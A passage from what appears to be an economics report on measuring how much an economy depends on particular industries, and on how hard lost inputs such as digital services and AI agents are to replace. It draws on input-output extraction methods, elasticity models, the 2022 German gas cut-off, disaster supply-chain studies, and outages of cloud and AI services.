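Strassert's method gives a single figure for each industry, so it is hard to tell dependence on suppliers from dependence on customers. Dietzenbacher and van der Linden (1997), in *Sectoral and spatial linkages in the EC production structure*, introduced a version that separates the two and applied it to seven European countries. They thought removing an entire industry was excessive, so in their version the industry keeps operating but loses either its domestic suppliers or its domestic customers.

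The measure of backward dependence treats the industry as importing all its inputs while it goes on producing and selling. This means setting the industry's column in A to zero and leaving final demand unchanged. The measure of forward dependence treats the industry as exporting all its output while it goes on buying at home. This means setting its row to zero in B, the matrix of sales shares behind the Ghosh inverse. Both measures divide the economy's total loss by the industry's output, so that large industries don't score highly just because they are large.

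| Loss as a share of the industry's own output | Digital services | Manufacturing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it buys nothing at home | 39% | 78% | 65% |
| When it sells nothing to domestic producers | 98% | 54% | 71% |

Digital services again ranks last as a buyer and first as a seller. The partial measures are closely related to the linkage indices. The backward figure equals (b_j − 1)/l_jj, and the forward figure has the same form, with the forward linkage in place of b_j. Dividing by l_jj lowers the scores of industries that trade heavily within themselves. Manufacturing and Energy tied on the forward index, but Manufacturing scores lower here because many of its sales are to other manufacturers.

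The forward version counts the loss of a supplier, but it keeps the Ghosh model's assumption that inputs are perfect substitutes. When Digital services stops selling at home, Manufacturing's output falls from 200 to 135. Output would not need to fall at all if manufacturers could import the same services, and it would fall to zero if they had no replacement and needed inputs in fixed proportions. The model's result lies between these extremes, but it is not based on evidence about how factories respond to shortages.

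Dietzenbacher and Lahr developed a different kind of partial extraction, in which an industry loses only a percentage of its capacity. This seems closer to the case of AI agents, which are likely to run part of an industry before they run all of it. In the example, halving what Digital services sells to other industries and final users reduces value added in Manufacturing and Energy by 12.8, almost exactly half the loss from a complete extraction. Dietzenbacher and Lahr found a similar pattern for American manufacturing in 2006. The loss of value added is nearly proportional to the share extracted, so extracting a tenth of the industry causes about a tenth of the loss from extracting all of it.

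This near-proportionality arises because removing half an industry removes roughly half its orders, so it is weak evidence about real shortages. A factory with only half the electricity it needs might keep running by closing one production line, or it might have to close completely, and the calculation cannot distinguish between the two.

### Extracting several industries together

Extracting Digital services costs Manufacturing 16.7, and extracting Energy costs it 31.1, a total of 48. But if both industries go at once, the only equation left is

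M = 0.30M + 110,

which gives an output of 157.1. Manufacturing therefore loses 43, or about 5 less than the separate effects suggest.

The 5 is manufacturing output that reaches its final users through both industries. For example, a manufacturer sells a turbine to a power company, which sells electricity to a data centre, which sells services to households. Removing either the power company or the data centre breaks this chain, so adding the separate losses counts the turbine twice.

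Double counting gets worse as the group grows. The three separate extractions reduce total output by 125, 149 and 284, including each industry's own output. These losses add up to about 559, which is more than the economy's total output of 400.

Temurshoev proved that the loss from extracting a group of industries is always smaller than the sum of its members' separate losses. The most important group may therefore not consist of the industries that rank highest individually, because two high-ranking industries may largely depend on the same supply chains. Temurshoev tested this on Australian tables for 1994–95 with 136 industries. For water use, dairy cattle ranked first (19.5% of the national total) and dairy products second (18.6%), just ahead of beef cattle (18.2%). But the most important pair was dairy cattle and beef cattle, which together accounted for 37.6%. Most of the water attributed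 to dairy products is already included in the figure for dairy cattle, so pairing the two adds little.

The industries with the largest separate effects sometimes also form the most important group, as the top four Australian industries did for both profits and wages. Checking this requires a search, though, and 136 industries can form more than 13 million groups of four.

Group extraction is relevant to AI because the same technology can enter many industries at once. Suppose one developer's agents handled purchasing in banks, shops and freight companies. Extracting each industry separately and adding up the results would overstate the trade that depends on the agents, because these industries also buy from one another. Extracting only the digital industry would miss most of that trade, because the agents' work appears in the output of the industries that use them. A better calculation would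 reduce all the affected industries together, each by the share of its work that the agents perform. This would combine Temurshoev's group extraction with Dietzenbacher and Lahr's partial extraction, but no study seems to have done this for AI.

In a hypothetical extraction, removing two industries together always reduces output by less than the sum of the losses from removing each separately. In a real failure, the combined loss can be larger than that sum, because one industry may be the backup for the other. For example, shops can switch to cash if card payments fail, or to cards if cash deliveries stop, but they cannot easily sell anything if both fail on the same day.

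### Results for digital and financial industries

Dietzenbacher and Lahr extracted each of 65 industries from the American table for 2006. Cassar's *Assessing structural change in the Maltese economy* did the same for 17 broader sectors in Malta in 2000, 2008 and 2010. Both studies used complete extraction and counted the extracted industry's own value added as part of the loss.

Keček, Boljunčić and Mikulić (2019), in *Hypothetical extraction approach for measuring total economic effects of Croatian ICT sector*, studied Croatia's information and communication technology (ICT) sector from 2010 to 2015. They set the rows of ICT products to zero instead of deleting both rows and columns. They also included the spending of households that earn wages from ICT and its suppliers, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

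| Study | Country and year | Industry | Loss of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietzenbacher and Lahr | United States, 2006 | Broadcasting and telecommunications | 4.0% |
| | | Publishing, including software | 1.9% |
| | | Computer systems design | 1.4% |
| | | Information and data processing | 1.1% |
| | | Banks and other credit institutions | 5.2% |
| | | Insurance | 3.0% |
| | | Securities and investments | 2.5% |
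| Cassar | Malta, 2010 | Information and communication | 6.6% |
| | | Finance and insurance | 8.8% |
| Keček and colleagues | Croatia, 2015 | ICT | 7.7% |

The separate losses for the four American digital industries add up to 8.4%, but this sum includes double counting, so it is only an upper limit on the loss from removing all four together.

Most of these losses reflect the industries' own size. In Malta, information and communication itself produced 5.5% of value added, so extracting it reduced value added in the rest of the economy by only about 1% of GDP. Extracting finance removed the industry's own 7.8% of value added and a further 1% elsewhere. The headline percentages are therefore a poor measure of how important these industries are to others.

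The rankings are also hard to reconcile with how much an economy depends on each industry. Extracting utilities from the American table lowers value added by 2.7%, compared with 9.7% for retail trade. In Malta, the loss is 2.8% for electricity, gas, water and waste management together, and 9.7% for arts, entertainment and recreation, a category that includes gambling. Cassar acknowledges in a footnote that an economy could to some extent function without some services but not without electricity or finance.

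In Cassar's partial extractions, Maltese utilities had the strongest forward linkages of any sector in all three years, but they never ranked higher than 14th out of 17 by complete extraction in terms of value added. Digital services showed the same reversal in the example, which suggests that complete extraction is a poor way to find suppliers on which others depend.

Estimates of ICT's importance in Croatia depend heavily on what researchers decide to include. Of the 21.8 billion kuna of value added that Keček and colleagues attribute to ICT in 2015, ICT producers generated 12.6 billion and their suppliers 3.5 billion. The remaining 5.8 billion came from household spending. If agents replaced many of the workers and the savings went to profits, the household part would probably shrink, and ICT would seem less important even if every Croatian business still relied on it.

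Accounting rules can matter just as much. Finance was a key sector in Malta in 2008 but weakly linked by 2010, although Maltese businesses had not stopped using banks. Cassar attributes most of the change to new European accounting standards, which added special purpose entities (companies set up for narrow financial or legal purposes) to the financial sector. The sector's share of national output rose from 2.4% to 31.9%, but its purchases from other Maltese industries increased little.

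### Why nobody has extracted AI

No published study seems to have extracted AI itself from an input-output table. The immediate obstacle is that official tables have no row for AI, and even their digital categories are rough. *Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) used the EXIOBASE tables to trace sales from ICT to the oil and gas industry. It had to count printing, photocopiers and cash registers as ICT because the tables combine them with publishing and computers. An extraction based on the same categories would remove these products along with software.

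Researchers can sometimes construct the missing industry. Croatia's table has no ICT sector either, so Keček and colleagues assembled one from several product lines and used additional data to remove the parts of wholesale trade, publishing and repair services unrelated to ICT. In *Measuring the Chinese bioeconomy*, Zhu, Cingiz and colleagues also applied extraction to an activity spread over many industries.

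Extracting AI from the table would require knowing how much of each industry's sales consists of AI services, which industries buy them, and what AI suppliers buy. Assuming that these suppliers resemble the rest of their industry would be risky. If AI agents account for a fifth of the output of Digital services in the example, and their suppliers use a fifth of every input the industry buys, extracting them reduces the output of Manufacturing and Energy by about 5. But AI uses a lot of electricity. If the same suppliers use 4 of the 5 units of energy that the industry buys, the loss rises to about 10, even though the agents and their customers are the same.

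Better data may eventually become available. The OECD has published a handbook for digital supply and use tables, which show digital industries and services separately within the national accounts. Several countries have produced first estimates, including figures for cloud computing. These figures are only a rough substitute for data on AI, since they include ordinary data storage and exclude agents that firms run on their own machines.

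## When a lost input can and cannot be replaced

Hypothetical extraction assumes that buyers can import whatever the removed industry used to sell. Without that assumption, the loss depends on how well buyers could manage with less of the product. Economists measure how easily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change using the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, producers need their inputs in fixed proportions, as in Leontief's recipes. At 1, buyers respond to a price increase by cutting back just enough to keep the product's share of their spending constant. At very high values, inputs are interchangeable. The elasticity has little effect on the size of the loss when supply changes slightly, but a very large effect when supply changes a lot.

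### Small changes

The benchmark for small changes is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity affects GDP in proportion to the industry's Domar weight:

% change in GDP ≈ λ_i × % change in the productivity of industry i,

where λ_i is the industry's sales divided by GDP.

In the three-industry example, Digital services has a weight of 0.49. If its productivity rises by 10%, the same staff and supplies produce 10% more output, and the extra output is worth 4.9% of GDP. Moving some programmers into factories would add at most a little more, because in an efficient economy the last worker hired in each industry already adds about the same value.

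The theorem weakens the case for using linkage rankings. Energy and Digital services both have a Domar weight of 0.49, although Energy has a higher backward linkage and a lower forward linkage. A 1% fall in productivity in either industry therefore lowers GDP by about 0.49%. Linkages affect this result only through sales. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) shows that the Domar weights of all industries add up to the average backward linkage, weighted by what final users buy. Both equal 1.95 in the example. Once sales are known, a linkage index adds no information about the effect of a small change.

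The theorem holds only if the economy is efficient. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) finds that it generally fails under partial information, so even industries with small Domar weights can have a significant effect on welfare. An agent that kept prices well above costs would also make the economy inefficient.

### Large losses

Walmart and American electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem they are equally important. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, use this comparison to show that the theorem is only a first approximation. Their more accurate version adds a term for how the Domar weight itself changes:

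change in log GDP ≈ λa + ½(dλ/da)a²,

where a is the change in the logarithm of the industry's productivity.

When an input becomes scarce and buyers struggle to replace it, its price rises by a larger proportion than its quantity falls. Buyers then spend more on it, its Domar weight grows, and each further loss reduces output by more than the one before. If buyers can easily switch to a substitute, spending on the scarce input falls and so does its weight.

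The oil crises of the 1970s illustrate the effect. The price of a barrel rose from $3.50 in 1972 to $31 after the second round of production cuts in 1979, and crude oil's weight in world GDP rose from 1.8% to 7.6%. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil output fell 13% below its trend. Multiplying that drop by the 1972 weight gives a loss of 0.23% of world GDP, while using the average of the two weights, 4.7%, gives 0.61%. The second calculation is only possible in hindsight because it uses the weight observed after the shock, so a forecast has to assume elasticities instead.

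Baqaee and Farhi modelled 88 American industries. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.9 between the products that consumers buy, 0.5 between labour and purchased inputs, and 0.001 between different purchased inputs. In this model, a large setback in oil and gas reduces GDP far more than an equal setback in retail trade, which has similar sales. This is partly because nearly every industry uses oil and gas, and partly because the oil industry buys few inputs from other industries, so sending it more supplies cannot raise oil output much.

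The ranking of industries can depend on the size of the loss. Construction is larger than oil and gas and matters more when the loss is small, but oil and gas matters more when the loss is very large. A single list of important industries therefore cannot cover both a slight deterioration in an agent's work and a complete stop.

The low elasticities have some support in the data. If they were all close to 1, industries' shares of sales would barely move from year to year, but the shares fluctuate about as much as they do in the model with low elasticities. However, this comparison is based on productivity changes alone, and changes in what people want to buy could explain part of the movement.

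### Two extremes for digital services

Suppose the digital industry's main suppliers withdraw, and rivals take over all their work at 5% higher cost. This is equivalent to a 5% fall in productivity, which by Hulten's theorem lowers GDP by about 2.4%.

If there are no rivals and every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, losing digital services stops both Manufacturing and Energy completely, because both use them, and GDP falls from 205 to zero. Hypothetical extraction reduced the output of these two industries by only 8%. All three results come from the same table and differ only in what they assume about replacement.

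Models with fixed proportions exaggerate the damage from losing an input because they treat every input as indispensable. Steel makers buy some restaurant services, presumably for canteens and for entertaining clients, so in such a model steel production would stop when restaurants close. Assuming a single moderate elasticity of substitution for all inputs understates the damage, because steel makers could then replace iron with restaurant meals.

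### Asking which inputs are essential

For *In and out of lockdown*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) asked industry analysts at the research firm IHS Markit to judge whether each of 55 industries could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs, assuming it had no stocks. The analysts could rate an input critical, important or non-critical. Of roughly 3,190 ratings, 15% were critical and 73% non-critical.

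| Input | Industries for which it is critical | Industries for which it is important | Share of UK output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | 31 | 3 | 3.2% |
| Land transport | 28 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Telecommunications | 26 | 11 | 1.6% |
| Chemicals | 21 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Repair and installation | 17 | 9 | 0.4% |
| IT services | 16 | 13 | 2.3% |
| Finance, excluding insurance | 10 | 19 | 4.3% |
| Retail trade | 2 | 3 | 4.7% |
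| Real estate | 1 | 3 | 7.8% |

An industry's size is a poor guide to these ratings. Real estate is the largest industry in the table and repair is the smallest, yet far more industries would have to stop without repair than without real estate.

The ratings have weaknesses. Almost every industry was rated by only one analyst, and the answers depend on the two-month horizon. A bank might manage for two months without new software, but not for even two hours if the systems it already runs went down. The analysts also gave their ratings in 2020, before firms were using AI agents.

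The ratings then went into a day-by-day model of the British economy. Each industry holds stocks of its inputs, and its output cannot exceed the limit set by its scarcest critical input:

maximum output = the smallest value of (stock of input j ÷ amount of j needed per unit of output), over all critical inputs j.

Shortages of non-critical inputs do not limit output. Important inputs can be treated as critical, non-critical or something in between. In the intermediate version, halving the supply of an important input cuts maximum output by a quarter, and losing it entirely cuts it by half.

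In May 2020, Pichler and colleagues used the model to forecast that the first lockdown would lower British GDP by 21.5% in the second quarter, compared with the end of 2019. The official estimate, published later, was 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions was 16.6%, and the Bank of England forecast 30%.

Pichler and colleagues then repeated the exercise with other assumptions about inputs. When they assumed fixed proportions for all inputs and kept the same assumptions about which workers the lockdown kept at home, the model produced a collapse of about 50%. When they assumed fully interchangeable inputs, it produced a fall about 5 percentage points too small.

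The forecast is weaker evidence for the ratings than these figures suggest. With milder assumptions about the lockdown, even fixed proportions overstated the fall by only 4 to 6 points. Assuming fixed proportions and a mild shock can give much the same total as assuming flexible proportions and a severe shock, so a good forecast of GDP does not confirm which inputs were essential. For individual industries, the typical error was about 12 points. The model predicted that car makers would produce 63% of their normal output, but they produced just over 20%. It assumed that imported parts would never run short, which may partly explain the error.

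Pichler and colleagues also simulated cutting the supply of one industry at a time. With the intermediate treatment of important inputs, an 80% cut in repair and installation halved the whole economy's output within a month. The same cut in personal and recreational services, a much larger industry, lowered output by 6%. The repair result shows how much a single rating can matter, but the figure itself is hard to believe. Most factories could postpone some maintenance, whereas the model makes their output fall in step with the supply of repairs.

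In these simulations, an industry's forward linkage predicted the damage from a cut in its supply very well when all inputs were needed in fixed proportions. When inputs were interchangeable, the industry's size predicted the damage instead. When the simulations used the analysts' ratings, both linkage and size helped predict the damage, but together they explained much less of the variation. The forward linkage is therefore most informative where buyers have no alternatives, but the input-output table does not show which cases those are.

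### The German gas cut-off

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 was a rare test of assumed elasticities, because economists had published estimates beforehand. Russia had supplied about 55% of the country's gas. On 7 March 2022, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3%.

The estimates assumed that other suppliers and a switch to coal in power stations would reduce the gas shortfall to 30%, and that the government and the central bank would prevent a wider slump in demand. A detailed model of many industries gave a loss of only 0.2% to 0.3%. A more cautious check used a single equation for the whole economy, with an elasticity of 0.1 between gas and other inputs, and gave a loss of 2.2%. Earlier research had found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.4 for households and up to 0.5 for industrial heating.

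Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. Much of the disagreement was about cascades, in which a gas shortage would stop chemical plants and the lack of chemicals would then stop the rest of industry.

Russia began cutting deliveries through its main gas pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report that German gas consumption from July 2022 to March 2023 was about 20% lower than in previous years (26% lower in industry and 17% lower in households). Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. According to the figures available in September 2023, GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022 but shrank by 0.4% and 0.1% in the two winter quarters. Moll and colleagues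 found no substantial cascade of losses through supply chains, partly because manufacturers could import gas-intensive products they had previously bought in Germany.

Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. Comparing GDP with such a forecast is also inexact, because nobody knows how much the economy would have grown with Russian gas. Still, a 12% loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by roughly that much, which is not credible.

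The main lesson that Moll and colleagues draw is that even a tiny elasticity helps a great deal. If gas supplies fall by 20% and the elasticity is zero, production falls by 20%. With an elasticity of 0.05, it falls by only 2.7%. These figures imply that gas makes up about 1% of costs. The same standard formula can show what happens at other elasticities and for larger shortfalls. If s is the input's share of costs, q is the fraction of the supply that remains and σ is the elasticity, then

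output = [s·q^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where 1 is normal output and the other inputs stay the same. For an input that makes up 1% of costs, the losses of output are:

| Elasticity | 20% of the input lost | 30% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% | 36% |
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The table supports the lesson for moderate shortfalls but not for severe ones. With an elasticity of 0.05, increasing the shortfall from 20% to 30% quadruples the damage, bringing it close to the 12% that the most pessimistic critics predicted. At any elasticity below 1, losing the entire supply reduces output to zero.

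The German experience is therefore strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it does little to distinguish among the other values, because with a shortfall of 20%, every elasticity from 0.05 upwards gives a loss of less than 3%. Germany also did well because the shortfall was much smaller than Russia's share of its gas supply. Gas from other countries replaced much of what Russia had supplied, and Germany entered the winter with gas in storage.

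Hassan's (2023) *Discussion of The Power of Substitution by Moll, Schularick, and Zachmann* adds that such predictions depend on governments preserving price signals and incentives. When the price of gas rises, users who can easily do without it stop buying, which leaves more for those who cannot. A supplier that chose which customers to refuse could prevent this, for example by cutting off glassworks while still supplying swimming pools. The elasticity for the whole economy would then understate the damage to the customers who were cut off.

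### What industry averages hide

All of these models treat an industry as if it were one large firm, but a refusal to supply usually comes from a particular company. Suppose that ten digital firms each sell 4 of the 40 that Manufacturing spends on digital services, and that one of them stops. The effect depends on facts that the input-output table does not record:

- If the ten firms sell the same service and have spare capacity, the other nine take over and manufacturers lose almost nothing.
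- If they sell the same service but have no spare capacity, manufacturers lose 10% of their digital services. With fixed proportions, they lose 10% of their output.
- If the firm that stops is the only one selling the software that controls the machines, and every factory uses it, all manufacturing stops.

Calculations based on industry averages can overstate or understate the damage from losing a firm. Baqaee and Farhi note that inputs from different industries tend to be hard to substitute for one another, while firms within an industry tend to be good substitutes. Losing an ordinary firm therefore usually does less damage than one would expect from its sales. Losing an exceptional firm with no close rival can do more, a risk that doesn't show up in an industry average.

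Research on regions gives an idea of how much these missing details matter. National tables do not show which states' suppliers sell to which states' buyers, so researchers usually assume a pattern. Luo, Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Partial Identification of Spatial Production Networks*, calculated the full range of patterns consistent with public American data, including a survey of goods shipments. They could determine which of two states a disruption on the Gulf coast would affect more for only 0.6% of pairs, and any state could have been among the most exposed tenth. Services and other sectors poorly covered by the shipment data accounted for more than half of the uncertainty.

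The same difficulty applies to firms, and probably more so to digital ones, because freight surveys don't cover their products. Finding the exceptional supplier requires records of which firms buy from which.

### Replacing the work of AI agents

Nobody has measured how easily firms can replace the work of AI agents, which is the elasticity that matters most here. Dueñas and Mandel report that existing evidence does not establish a common elasticity even for digital inputs in general. The evidence on gas and lockdowns still suggests what to examine.

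Whether a lost agent can be replaced depends partly on whether rival models are available. If a company can give another developer's agent the same instructions and permissions, losing the first agent does little harm. But a rival offers no protection if it runs in the same data centre or is built on the same underlying model. It may also lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who switches on the same day, so an agent that is easy for one customer to replace can be impossible to replace across a whole industry.

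Switching time matters because work cannot be stored. Germany could fill its gas storage before the winter, and a factory can keep a month's supply of steel, but a freight company cannot stockpile next week's routing decisions. Pichler and colleagues found that British service industries generally hold much smaller stocks relative to their sales than manufacturers do. If a company cannot operate at all without its agents, it loses about 0.3% of its annual output when switching takes a day and nearly 4% when it takes two weeks. A short but complete stop can therefore look mild in estimates for a whole year, like those for Germany.

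Retained staff can cover part of the gap, particularly if they do the essential tasks first. A hospital could put off its marketing, for example, but not its drug orders. But staff numbers alone may be misleading. If agents have allowed a payments company to process ten times as many transactions as before, even rehiring its entire former workforce would restore only a tenth of the current volume.

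Firms can also lose skills while the agents are working well. Bachmann and colleagues make the usual assumption that substitution becomes easier the longer buyers have to adjust. That seems right after an interruption, when firms can find new suppliers and train people. Before an interruption, substitution may become harder over time, because each year that agents do the purchasing or dispatching, fewer employees remember how to do it and the manual procedures become more out of date. If agents also get cheaper over those years, their Domar weight could shrink while they become harder to replace.

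## What real interruptions of supply have shown

Real interruptions can narrow the range of losses that the models predict, but only if the supplier stopped for reasons unrelated to its customers. When a recession hits a parts maker and a car maker together, both lose sales even if every part arrives on time. Natural disasters largely avoid this problem, because a hurricane can shut down a supplier without damaging its customers hundreds of miles away.

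### American disasters and hard-to-replace suppliers

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, traced the effects of major American disasters over about 30 years through the supply chains of listed companies. These companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, which shows who supplies whom. Barrot and Sauvagnat counted a supplier as hit if a disaster struck the county of its headquarters. They then compared its customers' sales growth with that of other companies, leaving out suppliers and customers less than 300 miles apart.

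The suppliers' sales growth fell by roughly 3 to 4.5 percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, with the largest drop about a year after the disaster. The customers' sales did not rise above normal afterwards, so the lost sales seem to have been permanent. The customers' share prices also fell by about 1%.

The drop observed at customers is far larger than the suppliers' share of costs would suggest. On average, the suppliers accounted for about 2.5% of a customer's cost of goods sold. If customers lost output in proportion to that share, a 4% shortfall at the supplier would reduce their output by 0.1%. If they needed inputs in fixed proportions and had no replacement, it would reduce their output by 4%. The observed drop is much closer to 4%. The 2.5% probably understates the suppliers' share of purchased inputs, since cost of goods sold includes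 wages, but even a 10% share would raise the 0.1% estimate only to 0.4%.

The damage depended heavily on whether customers could buy the same product elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat used three rough measures of how hard a supplier is to replace. The table gives the fall in customers' sales growth, in percentage points, after a disaster hit each kind of supplier.

| Sign that a supplier is hard to replace | Hard-to-replace supplier hit | Other supplier hit |
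|---|---|---|
| Its industry sells mostly differentiated goods, not standard commodities | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| It spends a lot on research and development | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| It has many recent patents | 3.9 | 2.0 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant at the 5% level. Hard-to-replace suppliers accounted for about the same share of their customers' costs as other suppliers did, and disasters did not reduce their sales any more. The two groups would therefore appear about equally important in an input-output table.

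When a hard-to-replace supplier failed, the customer's other suppliers lost sales too. This is expected when inputs are used in fixed proportions, since a car maker without gearboxes also needs fewer seats. Each dollar of sales that suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales at their customers. That ratio may not apply elsewhere, because the customers in this sample were much larger than their suppliers, so even a small percentage drop in their sales was a large dollar amount.

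In an article for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that their results extend to other shocks to single firms, such as strikes. An AI agent fitted closely to one company's systems would presumably also be hard to replace, but the data end in 2013, so they cannot be used to test this.

### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

The earthquake of 11 March 2011, with the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed, did most of its damage in four prefectures that produced 4.6% of Japan's output. Growth there fell by 2.2 percentage points in the next fiscal year. Given the size of the area, this would explain only about 0.1 points of the roughly 0.4-point fall in national growth.

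Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of which Japanese firms trade with which to see how far the shock had spread through supply chains. They excluded firms based in the four prefectures and grouped the rest by how many trading links separated them from the disaster area. Firms five or more links away were the comparison group. The table gives the shortfall in sales growth over the following year, in percentage points.

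| Distance from a firm in the disaster area | Firms that buy from it, directly or indirectly | Firms that sell to it, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Two links | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Four links | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Power cuts do not explain the pattern. Western Japan's grid runs at a different frequency from the east's and kept its normal supply, yet firms there showed similar losses. The pattern disappeared when Carvalho and colleagues shuffled the trading links at random. Some of the measured effect may come from companies that had factories inside the disaster area but headquarters elsewhere. Among firms with a single plant, the shortfall was 2.3 points for both direct suppliers and direct customers of firms in the disaster area.

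In Japan, the customers lost at least as much as the suppliers. A hypothetical extraction counts only the suppliers' lost orders, so it would have missed at least half the damage.

Carvalho and colleagues then used the same records to build a model of the whole economy. In the model, the disaster lowered GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without trade between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, it lowered growth by 0.21 points, so supply chains more than doubled the damage. The 0.47-point estimate is close to the actual slowdown, but other events also affected growth that year.

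The two disaster studies disagree about how easily firms can switch suppliers. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results fit a model in which inputs from different suppliers are strong complements. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that inputs from different firms can replace one another to a modest degree, while purchased inputs as a whole are hard to replace with labour and capital. Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement, since the American one contains only suppliers with a major customer and the Japanese one includes hundreds of thousands of ordinary firms. In an early version of their study, Carvalho and colleagues also found that Japanese firms with partners in the affected areas tended to start trading with others. An input-output table from before a disaster is therefore a better guide to the first months after it than to later years.

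### Failures of digital suppliers

Nobody seems to have produced comparable estimates of losses along the supply chain for the big digital failures of 2024 and 2025. Most of the usable figures come from the companies involved and their customers.

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It disconnected its systems on 21 February 2024 after a ransomware attack. Most pharmacy services resumed in early March and medical claims processing began to resume later that month, but some services took much longer. Before UnitedHealth bought it in 2022, Change had annual sales of about $3.5 billion, less than 0.1% of American health spending. Yet when the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient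 care, such as delayed authorisations for treatment.

While payments were held up, UnitedHealth lent hospitals, doctors and other providers about $9 billion, more than twice Change's annual sales. The loans show how much money was stuck, not how much care patients lost. Hospitals mostly kept treating patients and drew on cash reserves, much as a factory draws on its stock of parts.

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty software update on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and technicians had to repair large numbers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at roughly $500 million, about a sixth of CrowdStrike's annual revenue. Other airlines with the same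 software recovered sooner, and CrowdStrike has disputed Delta's account of who was to blame. The damage evidently depended on how well each customer could recover, which no measure of the supplier's importance would capture.

Three cloud failures occurred within a month in late 2025. On 20 October a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon database service disrupted the company's Virginia data centres, and many of the websites that rely on them, for about 15 hours. On 29 October a configuration error disrupted Microsoft's cloud for about eight hours. On 18 November an oversized file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, caused about three hours of severe disruption and interrupted services including ChatGPT.

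No official estimate of lost output seems to exist for any of the three. An estimate would have to separate lost sales from delayed ones, since a shopper who cannot place an order at noon may place it in the evening. Prorating annual sales over the hours of downtime would overstate the loss for a shop whose customers return later and understate it for an airline, which needs days to get crews and aircraft back into position.

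### Outages of AI services

AI services fail often enough for researchers to study the effects statistically. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI, cloud and related services since January 2025. It includes 709 disruptions at 17 AI developers that affected programmers and lasted between one hour and a day. Over the 21 months analysed, at least one of these developers was having such a disruption about 14% of the time. The most common cause, at 27% of the reports that gave one, was a failure at an upstream cloud provider, which can also disrupt rivals that use the same cloud. But 95% of the developers' reports gave no cause, so the true share could be quite different.

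Wu used the registry to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain where programs compete to profit from price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records the release of each program and the trades it makes. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of operators releasing new programs was about a third below normal. It fell by a similar amount two days later, perhaps because the outage had interrupted work at an earlier stage. Over four days the shortfall was about 15%, with a margin of error that barely excludes zero.

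Programs already in operation kept trading during outages, making 99% as many arbitrage trades as normal (95% confidence interval 96% to 102%). They have to react within milliseconds, and a call to a cloud language model takes several seconds, so they run without one. Their operators depended on AI to build the programs but not to run them. Losing access to AI does less harm in this case, just as a factory can keep running after losing the agent that wrote its scheduling software. If the agent itself decided on every delivery, losing it would disrupt the factory the same day.

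Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during the outages, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news. Share prices also moved less in response to trades, which suggests that fewer well-informed investors were trading. A 6% fall is large for a service less than a year old, but trading volume doesn't measure losses, and investors who postponed a trade by a few hours may have lost little.

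Outages also affect people differently depending on what the AI does for them. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from using it. This is evidence that using AI does not always erode people's skills. However, these workers were still answering customers themselves, and someone who only supervises an agent gets much less practice.

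### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in April 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts then issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. This is a good comparison because any news about a company reached both groups.

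The evidence on programmers is less consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian users were less likely to release software for two business days and then recovered. A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

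That last result may reflect how unreliable ChatGPT was at programming in early 2023. It is unlikely to hold for the agents of 2026, which write most of the code at leading AI companies. The test was also short. *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, notes that Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

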